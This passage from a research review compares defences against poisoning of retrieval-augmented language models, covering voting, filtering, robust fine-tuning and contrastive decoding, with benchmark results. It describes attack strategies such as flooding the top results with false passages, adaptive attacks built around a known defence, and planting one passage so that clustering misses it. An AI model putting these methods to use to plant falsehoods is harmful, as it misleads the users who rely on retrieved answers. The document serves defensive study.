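The other three defences barely changed PoisonedRAG's ASR, which was 60% to 62%. One rewords the question before the search, one removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and one removes passages whose embeddings have unusually large norms. The last two need a cut-off between normal and suspicious text, which is hard to set for a collection from many sources.

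Voting can't rely on a correct majority when almost every passage is false. RobustRAG still halved PoisonedRAG's attack success rate, perhaps because some of the false texts were not convincing on their own, but it did less well elsewhere. Across all the benchmark's datasets and attacks, the attack success rate stayed above 50% in most tests of RobustRAG and InstructRAG.

TrustRAG's high accuracy probably comes from GPT-4o-mini's parametric knowledge rather than from the passages. Across seven attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 1% to 33% without a defence and from 68% to 72% with TrustRAG. One would expect such steady results if the filter removed nearly all the passages and the model answered from memory. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found in the logs that TrustRAG often removed all five passages, even when all of them were clean. Removing every passage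 has much the same effect as switching retrieval off, which is a reasonable response to an attack on well-known facts but doesn't help with facts the model never learned.

This also explains why clustering can conflict with redundancy. TrustRAG's accuracy fell especially sharply on the benchmark versions with extra correct texts, probably because those texts resembled one another. A filter that searches for similar passages can flag as an attack the same repetition that helps the right answer win a vote.

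The last column of the table in effect measures clean accuracy, because Phantom, an attack meant to make the system refuse to answer, failed to get its planted passages into the top five. RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 15 points, TrustRAG by 17, AstuteRAG by 4 and InstructRAG by 1. The undefended system could already answer nearly all of these questions, so the defences had almost no errors to correct. The losses are consistent with Dahal and Xiong's finding that defences can introduce new failures.

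AstuteRAG and InstructRAG did much better against planted text written to make a model refuse to answer. AstuteRAG, for example, lowered the attack success rate from 87% to 1%. These attacks don't supply a competing answer, so the model can easily answer from its own knowledge.

### Attacks designed around a defence

RAG Security Bench tested every defence against the same existing attacks, so its results may overstate how well the defences work. For example, an attacker who knows that a system groups similar passages could plant only one passage, or several with different wording.

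The sparse-attention study did test adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker selects the false passage whose embedding is closest to the average of the true ones. With Llama on NQ, this raised the ASR under sparse attention from 17% to 23%, still below the 42% under ordinary attention. In another, the attacker sees the true passages before writing the false one, and in a third, the attacker revises the false passage after seeing the system's response. Sparse attention still had higher accuracy and a lower ASR than ordinary attention.

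A voting certificate holds whatever the false passages contain, so it does not depend on such tests. An attacker can defeat it only by getting more false passages retrieved than it tolerates. PoisonedRAG can fill nearly all of the top five places on NQ and HotpotQA, so a certificate that tolerates one or two false passages would offer no protection unless something else limits how many an attacker can plant.

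### What might happen on BioASQ

None of these defence studies used BioASQ, so we can only guess how well the defences would work on it from how they work in general. Defences that count exact strings could be weaker when a drug has several names. As an invented example, suppose three abstracts give the answer as "valproate", two as "valproic acid" and one as "VPA", and an attacker replaces two of the "valproate" abstracts with ones that give a false drug name. If the system treats the three original names as one drug, the right answer still wins by four votes to two. If it counts them separately, "valproic acid" and the false name tie for first place with two votes each.

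Yes/no questions avoid this problem and would suit voting, as long as the reader abstains when an abstract doesn't settle the question. Bondarenko and Viehweger found that models given no passages answer far more yes/no questions correctly than free-form ones, so yes/no questions should also suit TrustRAG and AstuteRAG.

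## Can training or decoding make a model resist, and does that carry over to other benchmarks?

Besides voting and filtering, which leave the reader model unchanged, researchers can fine-tune the reader on examples with bad passages or adjust its token probabilities as it writes. Both approaches have raised accuracy when passages are false. However, much of this work has the opposite aim of making models follow their passages more closely.

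### What the training examples contain

A training set for robustness pairs a question with several kinds of passage and specifies the desired answer for each. *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Which Pink Floyd album features the song 'Time'?", to which the correct answer is *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

| What the passage contains | Answer wanted if the aim is truth | Answer wanted if the aim is to follow the passage |
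|---|---|---|
| The right album | *The Dark Side of the Moon* | *The Dark Side of the Moon* |
| An overview of the band | The right album from memory, or abstention | The right album from memory, or abstention |
| A description of another band, Nirvana | The right album from memory, or abstention | The right album from memory, or abstention |
| A false claim that the song is on *Wish You Were Here* | *The Dark Side of the Moon* | *Wish You Were Here* |

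The aims differ only in the last row. Many training sets also contain no examples where the correct response is to abstain, which could teach a model to guess when it has no basis for an answer.

### Irrelevant passages

A small amount of training is enough to stop irrelevant passages from harming a model's answers. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 1,000 NQ questions. Each question came with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for another question, and the target was always the right answer. To avoid teaching the model to guess, they dropped questions that a large GPT-3 model could not answer. They also trained versions on two multi-hop benchmarks, using about 400 to 500 questions from each.

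With random passages, the trained models did about as well as models trained and tested without retrieval. Models trained only on top results were 3.2 points less accurate than those trained on a mixture of passages when tested with random passages, but only 0.2 points less accurate when tested with top results.

Yoran and colleagues did not train or test on false passages, and used none of the four benchmarks. Learning to ignore irrelevant passages may not help a model resist false ones, because it can recognize an irrelevant passage by its failure to answer the question, whereas a false passage does give an answer.

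### A discriminator for altered passages

Hong and colleagues trained a model to recognise false passages directly. They added a discriminator to FiD, a small network that takes FiD's internal representation of each passage and predicts whether the passage has been altered. They trained the two together to minimise

L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra

The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises misclassified passages. The third contrasts altered passages with unaltered ones, so that the more numerous unaltered passages do not dominate training. For GPT-3.5, they put the discriminator's verdicts in the prompt.

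These are the exact match scores on 256 questions from each benchmark, with passages that GPT-4 had rewritten:

| Benchmark and reader | Discriminator | 0% altered | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, FiD | No | 61.7 | 54.3 | 48.8 | 35.9 |
| | Yes | 60.9 | 60.6 | 53.5 | 48.1 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | No | 71.9 | 60.9 | 53.5 | 43.0 |
| | Yes | 76.2 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 53.1 |
| NQ, FiD | No | 62.5 | 50.8 | 39.1 | 28.5 |
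| | Yes | 62.5 | 52.0 | 41.4 | 30.1 |
| NQ, GPT-3.5 | No | 50.4 | 28.5 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| | Yes | 51.2 | 37.1 | 30.1 | 21.5 |

The discriminator helped in every test with altered passages, but once a quarter of the passages were false, GPT-3.5 would still have done better with no retrieval. Without passages, it scored 64.1% on TriviaQA and 32.0% on NQ.

When entity substitution had altered a quarter of the NQ passages, the discriminator found 65% of the altered ones, and 96% of the passages it flagged were altered. GPT-3.5, prompted to do the same task, found 51%, and only 32% of its flags were correct.

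The discriminator may have achieved this by learning to recognise traces of the editing, such as a name that doesn't fit its surroundings or the style of machine-written text. It probably did not rely on factual knowledge, because it assessed each passage separately and so could not compare them, and FiD answered fewer than 15% of NQ questions without passages.

A discriminator trained only on NQ also improved accuracy on TriviaQA. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that it does not rely on shortcuts, but the TriviaQA passages had been altered in the same way, so a shortcut based on editing traces would have worked there too. They also found that the discriminator had to be trained on both swapped names and machine-written falsehoods to handle both.

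### Training on the most harmful version

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, prepared four versions of each question. One had only a true passage, and the others added an irrelevant passage, a distractor or a counterfactual passage made by entity substitution. The target was always the right answer. At each step, their method calculates the model's loss (its error) on all four versions and trains mainly on the worst one:

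L = L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)²

The second term discourages large differences between the versions. The model also learns to classify the type of bad passage.

The training set had 4,500 questions from TriviaQA, NQ and WebQuestions, a benchmark of questions about entities. The table shows exact match on 3,000 other questions from the same benchmarks:

| Training of Llama 2 7B | True passage only | False passage added | Loss |
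|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 38.4 | 13.4 |
| True passages only | 74.0 | 65.4 | 8.6 |
| Mixture from Yoran and colleagues | 73.8 | 68.4 | 5.4 |
| All four versions | 80.2 | 79.2 | 0.9 |
| Adaptive training | 83.1 | 82.1 | 1.0 |

Training on all four versions removed nearly all of the accuracy loss from a false passage. Choosing the worst version at each step raised accuracy by about three points in both conditions but did not reduce that loss further. The prompt always contained a true passage, so the model only had to choose between two passages. These results do not show what it would do if an attacker had displaced all the true passages.

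### When every passage is false

Tu and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In defect detection, the model labels each of five passages as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant or incorrect. In utility extraction, it must answer correctly even when some or all of the passages are bad. They used 20,000 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and NQ for training and validation.

These are the average exact match scores of Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 test questions from each of the same three benchmarks. The detection-only version was also trained to answer questions from ordinary passages.

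| Passages | Untrained | Detection only | Extraction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 43.8 | 49.7 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Each has a 40% chance of being false | 32.8 | 41.3 | 39.9 | 44.2 |
| All false | 9.0 | 22.7 | 30.3 | 33.8 |
| All irrelevant | 7.1 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 28.2 |

Detection training helped most when some passages were still good, and extraction training helped most when none were. With both kinds of training, the model scored 33.8% when given only false passages, higher than the 26.5% the untrained model scored with no passages.

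The trained model did better with false passages than with irrelevant ones, so the false passages must have helped somehow. Tu and colleagues suggest that related text can help a model recall what it knows. Or the model that rewrote the passages may have left the right answer in some of them, since it had only 3 billion parameters. The same model also wrote the false passages for training, so the results do not show how well the resistance would hold against false passages from a better writer. They also do not show how well it would hold on SQuAD or BioASQ.

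### Adjusting probabilities during decoding

Contrastive decoding needs no training. It combines the next-token probabilities with and without the passage, using the weight τ introduced earlier. In the example about the capital of Poland, different weights give these results:

| Weight τ | Favoured answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (memory alone) | Warsaw | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | Warsaw | 2.1 to 1 |
| 1 (ordinary generation) | Kraków | 2 to 1 |
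| 2 | Kraków | 36 to 1 |

Context-aware decoding (CAD), a widely used method, always sets τ above 1. This helps correct a model's wrong memory, but it also amplifies the influence of a false passage, as in the last row. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) varies the strength of the adjustment with how severe the conflict is, but its method is also meant to make answers follow the passage.

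Jiang and colleagues, who put these methods into the common formula, propose Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), which compares the model's highest next-token probability with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model more confident, ARR sets τ above 1, and otherwise below 1. How far τ is from 1 depends on how much the full sets of next-token probabilities differ with and without the passage.

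If "Warsaw" and "Kraków" are the only options, the model's top probability is 90% without the passage and 67% with it, so ARR moves towards memory. The formula gives τ = 0.73, and "Warsaw" wins narrowly, by 1.08 to 1. But because ARR relies on the model's confidence, a convincing false passage can still push it towards the wrong answer. If a more persuasive passage had raised "Kraków" to 95%, ARR would favour the passage, and the odds for "Kraków" would rise from 19 to 1 to about 460 to 1.

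Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of conflict, with 400 questions each per model. These are the exact match scores:

| Model | False passage, model knows the answer: ordinary | CAD | ARR | True passage, model does not know: ordinary | CAD | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 21.8 | 75.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 | 0.3 | 22.5 | 91.3 | 70.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 | 89.5 | 25.8 | 85.8 |
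| Llama 2 13B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 86.5 | 66.0 | 84.3 |

ARR recovered at most a third of the answers that the false passage would have replaced. Three of the models also became two to four points worse at learning from true passages. With the true passages supplied by the benchmarks, ARR stayed within about a point of ordinary generation on HotpotQA and matched or beat it on TriviaQA, but on NQ, Qwen2.5 fell from 60.4% to 48.4%. ARR needs the model's probabilities, so it can't run on services that return only text.

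CAD scores low partly because its answers are badly formed. At high τ, Llama 3 continued into long sentences and Qwen2.5 shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and both kinds of answer fail exact match. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tuned CAD's strength on separate questions and scored answers by F1. CAD then lowered HotpotQA scores on ordinary passages slightly, from 63.5% to 60.8%, and left SQuAD scores almost unchanged.

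Their own method keeps an answer that appears in the passage and otherwise uses contrastive decoding to look for one that does. This raised F1 to 65.2% on HotpotQA and from 84.5% to 87.5% on SQuAD. It would be a poor defence against poisoning, though, because it accepts a false answer that appears in the passage and tries to replace a true one that doesn't.

### From TriviaQA to HotpotQA, SQuAD and BioASQ

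Kim and colleagues tested how well training carries over to other benchmarks, but they also trained models to follow conflicting passages. From each of TriviaQA and NQ, they took 250 questions that a model could answer on its own and 250 that it couldn't. They paired each question with the four contexts described earlier, producing 4,000 examples. They trained the model to abstain when neither it nor the context could supply an answer, and to give the replacement answer when the context contained one.

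They measured reliability, which gives credit for abstaining but limits it so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. If a is the share of questions on which the model abstains, their formula simplifies to

reliability = accuracy + a(1 − a)

After training, Llama 3 8B answered 43.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly and abstained on 26.5%. Its reliability score was about 63%, the sum of its accuracy and 19.5 points for abstaining. Before training, it almost never abstained unless told to, so its reliability equalled its accuracy.

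| Benchmark | Untrained: accuracy | Told it may abstain: accuracy | Reliability | Trained: accuracy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 62.2% | 53.1% | 71.0% | 67.9% | 81.9% |
| HotpotQA | 45.3% | 35.9% | 49.4% | 43.7% | 63.1% |
| SQuAD | 49.4% | 42.1% | 60.6% | 49.8% | 69.3% |
| BioASQ | 56.6% | 49.1% | 64.5% | 55.6% | 72.3% |

The gain in reliability carried over to all three new benchmarks, but the gain in accuracy over the plain untrained model did not. Other models did worse. Mistral 7B's accuracy on BioASQ fell from 59.1% to 43.7%, while its reliability rose from 59.1% to 68.4%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, telling the untrained model that it could abstain gave higher reliability on all three new benchmarks than training did.

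Some of the lost accuracy came from needless abstention. When the context was unhelpful but Llama 3 8B could answer without it, training reduced abstentions on TriviaQA and NQ to 18.2%, from 22.2% for the untrained model that had been told it could abstain. But on the five datasets not used in training, which include HotpotQA, SQuAD and BioASQ, abstentions rose from 12.4% to 21.3%.

Training a model to follow conflicting passages carried over much better to other benchmarks. After training, Llama 3 8B kept 11% of its known answers on the two training benchmarks, down from 39%, and 10% on the other five, down from 33%. It gave the replacement answer in about 85% of cases on both groups. If the passages had been poisoned, this training would have made the model easier to mislead on all seven benchmarks. Training towards the true answer might carry over equally well, but in these experiments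 only Hong and colleagues tested this, by training on NQ and testing on TriviaQA.

### Do stronger models need this training?

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, argue that elaborate robust training becomes unnecessary as models improve. They compared several methods, including simply training on one passage picked at random from the search results. A more elaborate method, IRM, penalises a model if its performance varies between different kinds of retrieved passages. These are some of the exact match scores:

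| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Random passage | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | HotpotQA | 3.3 | 30.9 | 34.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 4.3 | 52.7 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 23.3 | 36.0 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 58.8 | 60.6 | 57.2 |

IRM beat the simple method with Llama 2 but not with Llama 3. The simple method still raised Llama 3's HotpotQA score by almost 13 points, so the results are evidence against elaborate training, not against training in general. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to give short answers, especially for Llama 2, whose scores before training were close to zero.

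The simple method also carried over to other benchmarks, though unevenly. After training on HotpotQA, Llama 3 scored 61.9% on TriviaQA, slightly more than after training on TriviaQA itself. On NQ it scored 34.1%, compared with 30.0% without this training and 43.4% after training on NQ.

The study covers only ordinary retrieval errors, and the objection is much weaker for planted falsehoods. A stronger reader can often tell that a passage is irrelevant by reading it carefully, but that may not reveal that a plausible passage is false. Including false passages in the training data made a large difference in the experiments by Fang and colleagues and Tu and colleagues, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters. Far more capable models still accepted false documents in the search tests described earlier, so greater capability has not made such training unnecessary. These studies do not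 show how much it would help those more capable models.
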